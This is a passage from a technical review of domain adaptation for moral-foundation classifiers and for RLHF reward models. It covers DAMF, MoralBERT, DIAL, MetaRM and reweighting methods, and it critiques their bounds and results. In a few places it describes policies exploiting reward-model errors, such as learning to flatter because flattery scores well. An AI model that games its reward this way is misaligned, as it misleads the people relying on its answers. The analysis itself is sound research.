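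A developer can measure the source error on labelled source data and estimate the distance between the domains from unlabelled texts. Domain-adversarial training reduces both terms. Measuring $\beta$ would require target verdicts, which the developer doesn't have. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling rules of the two domains to differ little in practice. Their first example is a spam filter, and they assume that email users mostly agree about what spam is. Agreement is less safe to assume for moral text, where two communities may give the same post different verdicts.

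To estimate the distance between domains, researchers train a classifier to separate them and convert its error rate $e$ into the proxy distance $2(1-2e)$. This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The proxy only roughly approximates $d$ because it comes from a single classifier's error rate rather than from disagreements between pairs of classifiers. It can also be too low if the domain classifier is weak. For the theory to apply, Ganin and colleagues require the domain head to be at least as expressive as the task head.

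The bound is usually too loose to give a useful number. If a domain classifier is wrong a quarter of the time, the proxy distance is 1, and substituting it for $d$ adds .50 to the bound on target error. A bound that high guarantees nothing better than guessing on a yes-or-no verdict. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce.

Adversarial training also changes $\beta$, because $h^*$ can use only the features the encoder keeps. If the encoder removes a feature that matters only in the target, the source error and the distance may both be low while $\beta$ rises, and there are proofs that in some cases $\beta$ must rise.

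### DAMF

In *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023), Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman applied the method to moral text with a model called DAMF (Domain Adapting Moral Foundation inference model). Its labels come from Moral Foundations Theory. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024), Haidt and Joseph formulated the theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur across cultures. Each of the five foundations has a virtue and a vice, which gives DAMF ten labels: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation.

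A text can have several labels or none. The theory is descriptive, so a label means that a text appeals to a value or complains that it has been violated, not that the text is right. For example, "Stay home stay safe" is labelled "care".

Guo and colleagues used four datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Number after cleaning | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC | Tweets on six topics, including protests, a hurricane and an election | 18,991 | Trained annotators, majority vote |
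| Covid | Tweets about the pandemic | 2,430 | Manual |
| Congress | Tweets by members of the US Congress | 1,849 | Manual |
| eMFD | Passages from news articles | 35,985 | A crowd of 557 people |

The datasets differ in vocabulary and in how common each label is. Care and harm dominate the Covid tweets, while fairness is common in tweets about protests. The annotation tasks also differ. The eMFD annotators each received one foundation and marked every passage in an article that expressed it, whereas annotators of the tweets chose labels for a whole message. An adversary can make news passages and tweets look alike to the classifier, but their labels still come from different tasks.

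DAMF uses BERT as its encoder. A linear layer $W$ then transforms BERT's output, and both heads work from the result. The full loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{MF} - \lambda_D\,\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda_{trans}\,\mathcal{L}_{trans}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{MF}$ is the loss on the moral labels, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss of the domain head, which a gradient reversal layer turns against the encoder. The other two terms limit the damage. The reconstruction penalty is

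$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert \tanh(W_r u + b) - \tanh(u_{orig}) \rVert^2$$

where $u_{orig}$ is what BERT would have computed without adversarial training. It is low if a simple layer can recover the original representation from the new one $u$, and high if the encoder has thrown too much away. The identity penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{trans} = \lVert W - I \rVert^2$, is zero when $W$ is the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing, and it grows as $W$ moves away from that.

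Guo and colleagues needed these penalties because the adversary's strength is hard to control. If it is too strong, they warn, "it easily wipes out useful information in the feature embeddings", and the moral predictions suffer. They therefore trained for 15 of the 60 epochs (passes through the data) without the adversary and then raised its weight gradually:

$$\lambda_D = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\gamma p}} - 1, \qquad p = \frac{\text{epoch} - 15}{60}$$

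Since $p$ ends at .75, the weight peaks at about .04 for $\gamma = 0.1$, at .36 for $\gamma = 1$ and at almost 1 for $\gamma = 10$. The researchers chose $\gamma$ from these three values separately for each combination of training and test data.

The task head also receives a domain vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the dataset a text came from. The method trains the encoder to remove this information so that its features mean the same across datasets, while the vector lets the head learn that one dataset's annotators use a label more freely than another's. This probably helps only on the training datasets, because target texts never pass through the task head during training, so the moral loss never adjusts the weights for the target's entry in the vector.

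### What DAMF's results show

The table shows some of the 28 combinations that Guo and colleagues tested. The scores are F1 averaged over the ten labels, with common labels counting for more. The dictionary method uses no training data. It compares a text's average word vector with the average word vector of each label's entries in a moral dictionary. AFLite, an alternative method for improving transfer, deletes training texts that a very simple classifier already labels correctly, because these may contain spurious cues.

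| Training data | Test data | Dictionary | BERT | BERT with AFLite | Adversary | Adversary and class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMFD (news) | Congress | .23 | .14 | .13 | .21 | .33 |
| Covid | Congress | .23 | .10 | .26 | .12 | .35 |
| Covid | MFTC | .38 | .20 | .20 | .23 | .26 |
| eMFD (news) | MFTC | .38 | .22 | .20 | .30 | .34 |
| Covid, Congress and eMFD | MFTC | .38 | .31 | .31 | .33 | .43 |
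| MFTC | Covid | .43 | .49 | .61 | .52 | .56 |

The full model beats plain BERT in all 28 combinations. The dictionary beats the full model in four of them, all with MFTC as the test set, and AFLite beats it in two.

Most of the improvement appears only when class weighting is added. Averaged over all 28 combinations, the adversarial version scores about .03 higher than BERT, and the full model scores another .06 higher. The table has no row for weighting without the adversary, so BERT with weighting alone might have done as well as the full model.

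Even the .03 gain over BERT may not come from the adversary. Compared with the BERT baseline, the adversarial version also has a larger task head, the domain vector, and up to 60 epochs of training instead of 20. In 11 of the 28 combinations, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which keeps the adversary's weight below .04, and switched off the reconstruction penalty. If the adversary caused the gain, it should be smaller in these 11, but it averages .03 there too, slightly more than in the other 17. Each setting was chosen for its own pair of datasets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives a reason to look for another cause.

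Class weighting multiplies the loss on texts that have a label by $w$, the number of training texts without the label divided by the number with it. If 5% of the training texts appeal to loyalty, $w$ is 19. Suppose a text has a true probability $p$ of carrying the label. A model that minimises the weighted loss will output

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

which is above one half whenever $p$ is above $1/(1+w)$. In the loyalty example that cut-off is 5%. For a model flexible enough to fit the data, weighting therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to the label's share of the training data. Guo and colleagues present it as a remedy for label shift, but the weights contain no information about how common a label is in the target. They mention estimating this as future work.

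Their breakdown by label, for a model trained on Covid tweets and tested on 370 Congress tweets, fits this account. Without weighting, the model scored 0 on six of the ten labels because it had almost stopped using them. With weighting, it found 97% of the tweets that appeal to authority, but only 12% of the tweets it labelled as appealing to authority did so. These figures imply that it applied the label to about four in five tweets.

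Based on the number of tweets with each label in the breakdown, a baseline rule that attached all ten labels to every tweet would score about .28. The full model scores above this (.35), while the dictionary (.23), the adversarial version (.12) and BERT (.10) score below it. The jump from .12 to .35 therefore mostly reflects a change from a model that hardly uses most labels to one that uses them very freely. There is also some doubt about the size of the jump, because the per-label scores in the breakdown average about .24 unweighted and .33 weighted.

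### MoralBERT on social media and song lyrics

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, come closer to isolating the adversary's effect, because they used class weights both with and without it. Their adversarial version copies DAMF's transformation layer, gradient reversal and two penalties. They collected 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit posts and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, and trained a separate classifier for each virtue and vice. They tested the classifiers on new data by training on two platforms and holding out the third.

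When they trained on Twitter and Reddit and tested on Facebook, average macro-F1 rose from .51 to .55. The average hides large movements in both directions:

| Label, tested on Facebook | F1 on posts with the label, plain | F1 on posts with the label, adversarial | Macro-F1, plain | Macro-F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .26 | .29 | .43 | .55 |
| Betrayal | .05 | .08 | .42 | .53 |
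| Loyalty | .18 | .16 | .58 | .56 |
| Cheating | .16 | .17 | .52 | .42 |
| Average of ten labels | .22 | .24 | .51 | .55 |
| Oppression | .05 | .09 | .49 | .30 |

The average excludes oppression, which belongs to a sixth foundation, liberty and oppression. The researchers had labels for this foundation only in the Facebook data and part of the Twitter data, so they trained the model for it on tweets alone.

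For cheating, the score on posts with the label barely moved, yet macro-F1 fell by .10. Macro-F1 averages that score with the score on posts without the label, so the second score must have fallen from about .88 to .67. The adversarial model was evidently wrongly applying the cheating label to many more ordinary posts. For fairness, the score on posts without the label rose instead, from about .60 to .81. Most of the change in macro-F1, whether a gain or a loss, therefore comes from how readily the model applies a label, which moving a threshold can also change.

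The average gain on posts that carry a label is .02, and the reported standard deviation of each score is .03. The standard deviation comes from resampling the test posts and doesn't include variation between training runs. Preniqi and colleagues call the improvement on new platforms marginal. On Twitter and Reddit they also found small average gains, with clearer gains for a few labels such as degradation.

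The same group then tried the method on song lyrics, a target much further from its training data. For *Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024), two annotators labelled 200 songs. On the 50 songs they both labelled, their agreement averaged .86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 2,721 synthetic lyrics. Each prompt named an artist to imitate and one to three moral values to express, and told GPT-4 not to mention morality directly.

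| Model | F1 on songs with the label | F1 weighted over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT with adversary, trained on social media | .42 | .75 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | .43 | .75 |
| BERT trained only on synthetic lyrics | .45 | .80 |
| MoralBERT with adversary, trained on both | .46 | .80 |

Adding roughly 36,000 human-labelled posts and an adversary to BERT's training on a few thousand synthetic songs raised its score by .01, well within the margin of error. The synthetic songs bring the source closer to the target before training starts, so there is less difference for alignment to remove. However, their labels reflect GPT-4's interpretation of each foundation, and a model trained on them will learn any mistakes in that interpretation.

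In the lyrics experiment, the domain head distinguished only the domains in the training set. MoralBERT's adversary apparently worked the same way, making the model's features for the training platforms more alike without using data from the test platform. DAMF, by contrast, included unlabelled target texts in every batch. The Ben-David bound depends on the distance between source and target, and making two sources alike doesn't necessarily reduce that distance.

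### Large language models on the same labels

Preniqi and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to label the Facebook posts. It reached a macro-F1 of .57 without training on moral labels, slightly higher than both versions of MoralBERT. That comparison is now dated, since newer language models have labelled the same Twitter and Reddit datasets, and the results conflict.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared five prompted models with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that they fine-tuned on moral labels. They merged each virtue with its vice and counted a text as positive if any annotator had marked it. The best prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, averaged an F1 of about .46 on Reddit and .53 on Twitter across the five foundations. DeBERTa scored .58 and .74 when trained and tested on the same platform. When trained on one platform and tested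 on the other, it scored .49 and .60, still higher than the prompted models.

DeBERTa's lead after a change of platform is small and may be partly artificial. Its published miss rates and recall values don't add up to 1, so they must come from different thresholds. By contrast, the prompted models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to choose.

The DeBERTa results also help explain the collapse in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, where models trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit found almost none of the posts about authority and only 4% of those about care. DeBERTa, trained and tested on the same platforms, had an AUC of .78 for authority and .82 for care, and found 60% and 73% of the positive posts. The two studies used different base models and different rules for counting a post as positive,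 but a classifier trained on Twitter can evidently still rank Reddit posts reasonably well, so a badly placed threshold is a likely cause of much of the collapse.

A month later, Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and reported that the models typically rank among the best quarter of human annotators. The table shows the share of positive Reddit comments that Claude Sonnet 4 missed in each study:

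| Foundation | *The Moral Gap* | *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
| Purity | 70% | 8% |

The two studies used the same model and comments, though perhaps different prompts, and differed mainly in what counted as a correct answer. The first study counted a comment as positive if even a single annotator marked it. The second used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the most probable label from all their answers. By that standard, the average human annotator missed 53% of positive cases across the three datasets, while the language models missed 19% but raised more false alarms (16% against 10%).

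The second method gives the language models an advantage, because Skórski and Landowska counted each model as an additional annotator, so its own answers helped determine the labels they judged it against. The news data had only about 1.3 human annotations per passage, which gives the model's answer a great deal of influence. The rankings for Reddit are also coarse, because only six people annotated the comments.

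In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the prompted models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases, was similar across platforms, at 84% on Reddit and 82% on both news and Twitter. This is some evidence that prompted models depend less on platform than fine-tuned ones do, as one would expect, since they weren't trained on a single platform's labels. The study includes no fine-tuned classifier, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

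These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that they distinguish the foundations in a way that matches human judgements. The models acquire this structure from ordinary text, and later training changes only parts of it. A prompted model may therefore represent an appeal to loyalty and still answer "no" because its threshold for "yes" differs from the annotators'. For the F1 scores in their 2026 comparison of moral classifiers, Fu and Rizoiu tune this threshold separately for each label on a shared validation set.

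## Reward models adapted to unlabelled data

A developer who wants a reward model for Korean legal questions may have thousands of English comparisons and plenty of Korean answers, but no judgements of which Korean answers are better. DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), which Wu and Choudhury introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trains a reward model on both the labelled comparisons and the unlabelled answers. It does for reward models roughly what gradient reversal does for moral classifiers. It can also help when a reward model goes out of date during training, because the language model's newest answers are also unlabelled text. DIAL works well when good answers in the source domain resemble good answers in the target domain more than they resemble bad ones, but developers can't check this using unlabelled text.

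### How DIAL trains a reward model

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, a small open language model from Google, which turns a prompt and an answer into a representation. A linear reward head computes a score from the representation. A second head, the critic, is a small neural network that estimates how far apart the source and target representations are.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If the source representations are the numbers 0 and 1 and the target representations are 10 and 11, the distance is 10. An equivalent definition suits neural networks better:

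$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[d(z)]$$

Here $d$ ranges over all functions whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the example, the best choice is $d(z) = -z$, which averages −0.5 on the source and −10.5 on the target, a difference of 10. The critic serves as $d$. Without a limit on its slope, the difference could grow without bound, so DIAL adds a gradient penalty, $(\lVert \nabla d \rVert - 1)^2$, which pushes the slope towards 1 at source points, target points and random points in between.

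Each round of training has three steps:

1. Hold the language model fixed and update the critic to widen the gap between its average on source text and its average on target text, minus the gradient penalty.
2. Hold the critic fixed and update the language model to narrow that gap.
3. Update the reward head and the language model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled source comparisons.

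The critic's slope matters when the domains start far apart. In the earlier gradient reversal example, a target text at $u = 2$ received a push of .12 towards the source. At $u = 10$ the domain head's prediction is almost certain, so the push falls to .00005. A well-trained Wasserstein critic has a slope of about 1 however large the gap is, so the language model still receives a useful gradient.

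### Results on four kinds of transfer

Wu and Choudhury tested four settings. In the first, the source was English answers from three Reddit forums, and the target was machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In the second, the source was Reddit posts that a language model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was the original posts. The third used the safety dataset CValues, with ten labelled comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples. In the fourth, the source was fragments of student essays, 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole essays of 200 to 600 words.

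The table gives accuracy for the first three settings, averaged over forums, languages or samples, and correlation with human scores for the essays. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how well the two rankings agree. The last two rows are oracles, which learn from target verdicts that DIAL doesn't have.

| Method | Translated posts | Informal posts | Ten examples | Essays, Pearson | Essays, Spearman |
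|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | .56 | .55 | .63 | .408 | .394 |
| Source comparisons only | .62 | .67 | .84 | .516 | .508 |
| Source comparisons, plus practice at writing the preferred source answers | .61 | .65 | .75 | .567 | .562 |
| Source comparisons, plus practice at predicting target text | .62 | .65 | .73 | .567 | .558 |
| DIAL | .66 | .70 | .92 | .577 | .556 |
| Oracle: target comparisons | .66 | .73 | 1.00 | .857 | .855 |
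| Oracle: both sets of comparisons | .68 | .73 | | .860 | .857 |

On translated posts, DIAL does as well as training on target comparisons. Translation is close to an ideal case, though, because the Korean posts have the same content as the English ones and their verdicts come from the same Reddit users, so this is covariate shift by construction. The experiment shows that a reward model can apply one community's preferences in another language, but it didn't test whether Korean speakers share them.

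The safety result looks the most impressive, but it is about scarce labels more than shift, because source and target come from the same distribution. On three random samples of ten labelled examples, DIAL reached .85, .97 and .94, against .82, .86 and .85 without the unlabelled text. The first gain is smaller than its standard error of .04. Training on all the labels gives an accuracy of .999, so something in these answers must separate the safe from the unsafe almost perfectly. If the unlabelled answers already fall into two groups, the ten labels are needed only to identify which group is safe.

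The essays are the hardest test, and DIAL closes less than a fifth of the gap in Pearson correlation between training on source data alone and training on target labels. The simpler method, practising on preferred source answers, closes nearly as much and has a higher Spearman correlation, although differences of .01 are within the variation between runs. One likely reason for the small gains is that the human scores measure different things. A grader rating the effectiveness of a single piece of evidence doesn't have to judge whether the whole essay is coherent.

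### What the theorem leaves out

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a theorem. Let $f$ be the true reward, which decides which of two answers wins. The error of a reward model $r$ in a domain $D$ is

$$\epsilon_D(r,f) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{loss}}) - r(x,y_{\text{win}})\big)\big]$$

which is near 0 when $r$ scores winners far above losers. The theorem assumes one $f$ for both domains and a limit $K$ on how much $r$ can change per unit of distance between inputs. It concludes that

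$$\epsilon_T(r,f) \leq \epsilon_S(r,f) + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the source and target distributions of prompts with single answers.

The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish this. Its first step replaces the error with the average of $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ over pairs of answers, which drops $f$, even though $f$ determined which answer was the loser. If the order of the two answers is arbitrary, the average is one half for every reward model, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. If $y$ is always the loser, the average is the right quantity, but the distribution of single answers is the wrong one to compare, because it mixes winners with losers.

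A later step averages over the second answer $y'$ and treats the result as one function, $h_r(x,y)$, that applies in both domains. But $y'$ is drawn from each domain's own answers, so each domain has its own function. The Wasserstein distance limits only how much the average of a single function can differ between two distributions, so it gives no limit here.

The bound can fail badly. Suppose two forums discuss the same question and the same two answers, A and B. The prompts differ only in the forum's name, and the two versions of each input are .1 apart. The source forum prefers A and the target forum prefers B. The assumption of a single true reward $f$ still holds, because the forum's name is part of its input. Let $r$ have $K = 1$ and score A four points above B in the source, where its error is $\sigma(-4) = .018$. The theorem bounds the target error by .018 + .05 = .068. But each answer's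 score under $r$ can change by at most .1 between the forums, so A still scores at least 3.8 points above B in the target, where the error is at least $\sigma(3.8) = .978$.

The bound becomes valid if the distance compares ordered triples of prompt, loser and winner, because the error is then an average of one fixed function. But measuring that distance requires target verdicts, which the developer lacks. The Ben-David bound shows this limitation more clearly because it keeps the unknown part as a separate term, $\beta$.

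Another problem is that the theorem uses a distance between inputs, which training can't change, while DIAL reduces a distance between representations. Applying the theorem to representations would require the true reward to be a function of the representation, so two inputs that the language model maps to the same point would need the same true reward. Aligning the representations can itself break that condition. The measured distance can also fall without tightening the bound. If the language model shrinks every representation tenfold, the distance falls tenfold, but the reward head can multiply its weights by ten and give exactly the same scores. $K$ then grows tenfold, so the bound stays the same. DIAL's gradient penalty doesn't prevent this because it applies to the critic and not to the reward head.

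So a small critic distance and a low source error together guarantee nothing about error on the target, although the experimental gains are still real.

### Fruit and vegetables

Wu and Choudhury give an example of their own in which alignment could go wrong. The task is to pick the odd one out from a list. In the source, the lists contain fruit and the odd item is a vegetable. In the target, the lists contain vegetables and the odd item is a fruit. Take one right and one wrong answer from each list, as a comparison does:

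| Domain | Answer | Right? | Is it the odd one out? | Is it a vegetable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Carrot, in a list of fruit | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Source | Apple, in a list of fruit | No | 0 | 0 |
| Target | Apple, in a list of vegetables | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Target | Carrot, in a list of vegetables | No | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the representation is one number, taken from one of the last two columns. Each column is half ones and half zeros in both domains, so the Wasserstein distance is zero whichever is used. Each also gives the right answer for every source comparison. In the target, "odd one out" is always right and "vegetable" is always wrong. DIAL's loss is the same for both, so training may settle on either.

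The distance the critic measures depends on the balance between ones and zeros in each domain. If training used all five items in each list, a fifth of the source answers and four fifths of the target answers would be vegetables, and the distance would be 0.6. This difference doesn't show up in preference data because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data. If half the target lists contained only desserts and a snack, a quarter of the target answers would be vegetables instead of half, so the "vegetable" representation would no longer align the domains.

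Their experiments used more varied lists and got better results. They trained on one of five food categories and tested on another, with the odd item drawn from any of the remaining categories. A model trained on fruit might learn "choose what isn't a fruit". On a list of snacks, this rule is wrong when the odd item is a fruit and otherwise leaves five items to guess from, so it would score .15. Source-only training averaged .32 over the 20 pairs of categories, so the models had usually learned something better than that rule, but it scored .09 when trained on fruit and tested on snacks. DIAL averaged .56 and improved on source-only training in every pair, although it still chose the wrong item nearly half the time.

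A reversal like the one between fruit and vegetables could also occur in judgements of conduct. Blunt criticism may mark a good answer on a forum for writers but a bad one on a forum for the recently bereaved. A representation of bluntness could align the data from the two forums yet reverse every verdict on the second.

### When training itself causes the shift

Wu and Choudhury also use DIAL to adapt a reward model as the language model's answers drift during training. They train the language model against the reward model for one epoch with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and collect one new answer per prompt. They then adapt the reward model to those answers, with the old comparisons as the source, and repeat the process.

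Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on 227 prompts from XSTest, a dataset of questions that either deserve a refusal or only sound as if they do, such as how to kill a Python process. Another language model checked whether each answer complied or refused, which provided an objective standard. Over 20 epochs and three runs, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They also halved the learning rate every five epochs in the DIAL runs, but they report that the same schedule didn't help the fixed-reward runs.

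This kind of alignment could become harmful as the policy improves. Half the answers in the old comparisons are losers. Suppose 90% of the policy's answers are now good. If the two sets of representations match completely, half the policy's answers must lie where the old losers lie, even though only 10% of its answers are bad. So at least 40% of its answers are good but get scored like losers by the reward head. In DIAL's experiments the weight on alignment was only 0.01, which may have kept the match loose enough to avoid this.

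Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from a different symptom. As training goes on, the reward model gives the policy's answers to the same prompt increasingly similar scores, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. They measure the spread of scores over $k$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{J}_\theta = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(\lvert r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)\rvert\big)$$

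Each update first moves the parameters a small step uphill on $\mathcal{J}$, to $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla \mathcal{J}_\theta$, which spreads out the new answers' scores. It then computes the gradient of the preference loss on the old human comparisons at $\theta'$ and applies it to the original $\theta$. For a small step, the loss at $\theta'$ is roughly $\mathcal{L}_\theta + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_\theta\cdot\nabla\mathcal{J}_\theta$, which is low when changes that separate the new answers also help rank the old ones correctly.

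The method needs no labels for the new answers, but $\mathcal{J}$ is the same whichever answer scores higher. Scores of 1 and 3 count as better separated than 1 and 1.1 even if the answer with 3 is the worse one. Only the old comparisons train the model to score the better answer higher, and they help with new answers only as far as what the model learned from them generalises.

Dou and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 over several rounds, adapting the reward model before each one. The table shows on how many of 100 prompts people preferred the trained model and on how many they preferred the starting model. The rest were ties.

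| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 20 | 44 to 17 | 54 to 30 |
| 2 | 63 to 9 | 65 to 8 | 57 to 31 |
| 3 | 72 to 6 | 69 to 2 | 63 to 22 |
| 4 | 68 to 5 | 65 to 12 | 77 to 16 |
| 5 | | | 69 to 19 |

With 100 prompts, a fall of four or even eight points could be chance. But the win rate fell after the third or fourth round on all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgements show the same pattern. The reward was still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, so it gave no signal to stop. Dou and colleagues say that a developer still needs people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop, so the method reduces the labels needed for training but still requires some for checking.

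In a later method, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give the reward model information from inside the policy. They feed it the policy's last-layer activations, so it can respond as the policy changes. After each policy update, they retrain a small part of the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers, the method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without it.

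This method derives new labels from the reward model's own scores. Huang and colleagues form pairs from the extreme scores because they consider those pairs more reliable, which is sensible when errors are small and random. But if the policy has learned to flatter because flattery scores well, the most flattering answer is labelled as preferred and retraining reinforces the error. The reported gains suggest that this problem didn't dominate in their experiments.

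### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the human verdicts and change how much each one counts. If the current policy is likely to produce the two answers in an old comparison, that comparison should count for more. Write $\pi^1$ for the policy that produced the original answers and $\pi^i$ for the current one. The importance weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

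Under the covariate-shift assumption, the probability that people prefer $a_w$ to $a_l$ is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The probability of the prompt cancels too, so these weights don't correct for a change in what users ask. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a 2026 paper, keeps separate terms for the shift in prompts and the shift in the policy.

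Minimising the weighted loss gives the best reward model for the current policy's answers when data is unlimited, but with limited data the weights can increase the model's error. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight $W$. One of the bound's two terms also shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping that term constant when $W$ goes from 1 to 10 takes 100 times as many comparisons.

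For text, weights can become far larger than 10. For a pair of 100-token answers, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, if every token is 5% more probable under the new policy, and about 1/28,000 if every token is 5% less probable. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, $\eta = 0.001$. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing such an exponent, where a smaller one makes the estimate less noisy but corrects less of the shift. An exponent of 0.001 can leave very little correction, since it turns 17,000 into 1.01 and 1/28,000 into 0.99.

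The results are nonetheless good. Ackermann and colleagues train the policy in stages and retrain the reward model with new weights before each later stage. They report the win rate, which is how often a large "gold" reward model, used in place of people, scores the policy's answer above a reference answer. On summaries, three stages raised the win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% for Pythia 1B, a small open model, and from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Gains on chatbot prompts were about three points for both models. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the feedback instead, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

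Much of the gain seems to come from another change. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues penalise drift from the latest policy instead of from the starting model, arguing that the new reward model is accurate there. In a single run of each version, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, and PPO with the moving penalty and the original reward model scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. That leaves at least 1 and at most about 4 of the 12 points for the reweighted reward model. Repeated runs of the full method in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points.

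Even those points may come from retraining itself. The published tests cover exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, with win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% and no clear trend. They don't include an exponent of zero, which would mean retraining the reward model without weighting. Retraining alone might help because the new reward model's mistakes may differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. The same doubt applies to MetaRM, since Dou and colleagues don't report a version with the extra rounds but without the new reward-model update.

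*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) suggests a less drastic way to control the weights, which is to compute them from a representation instead of the raw input. Inputs that share a representation then share an averaged weight. For reward models, this could mean weighting an answer by its tone and content instead of its exact wording. The paper proves that this reduces variance if the representation keeps all the information relevant to the prediction, and that target error can rise if it doesn't. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, latent weighting had the highest average accuracy of the four variants of the method compared. An advertising study, *Beyond IPS* (2026), weights its data towards a mixture of several candidate policies, so that one reward model can work for all of them.

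### What fresh labels would add

The alternative to reweighting is to ask people about the policy's new answers. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this the usual defence and note that every round requires another batch of annotations and another training run. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on eight graphics processors, reweighting required no new labels and lengthened training only from 549 to 653 minutes. Their original dataset had about 278,000 comparisons, and collecting that many again at every stage would take a lot of human work.

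It is harder to say how much accuracy is lost by doing without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges, so they could have labelled the new answers with little effort. A run with those labels would have shown the most that any correction could achieve, but they don't report one. The essay experiment gives the clearest indication of how much target labels can help, with a correlation of .857 when they were used and .577 for DIAL, but it involved a fixed target and thousands of labels. Clymer and colleagues found that six target examples among 650 could reverse a result, which suggests that a small number may sometimes be enough.

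Some rewards also stay accurate without correction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a policy produced during each training run. The average gap between the reward's predicted probability of a correct answer and the actual frequency was .074, compared with .141 for a standard judge built on the same model. The reward's gap stayed flat as the policy changed. This check is harder for verdicts on conduct, which have no answer key, so a developer has to pay people to do it.

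If the budget covers only a few labels, it matters which answers receive them. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that labels on typical answers can miss rare ones that the reward model badly overrates, and training will make those answers common. Their method, envelope sampling, draws samples from the model that would result from training against the current reward, with extra weight on that model's less likely answers. Experts label these samples, and their labels are used to correct the reward before the real training starts.

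They prove the advantage in a simplified case with one good answer and $K$ bad ones, all of which the reward model prefers to the good one. In this case, each label corrects only the answer it is attached to. If 100 bad answers together make up 0.1% of the model's outputs, 71,000 labels on typical outputs will, with 95% probability, still leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find every bad answer with the same probability. Both numbers are probably too high, because in practice one label can correct many similar answers. For instance, a developer who sees one flattering reply can rewrite the scoring rules for flattery in general.

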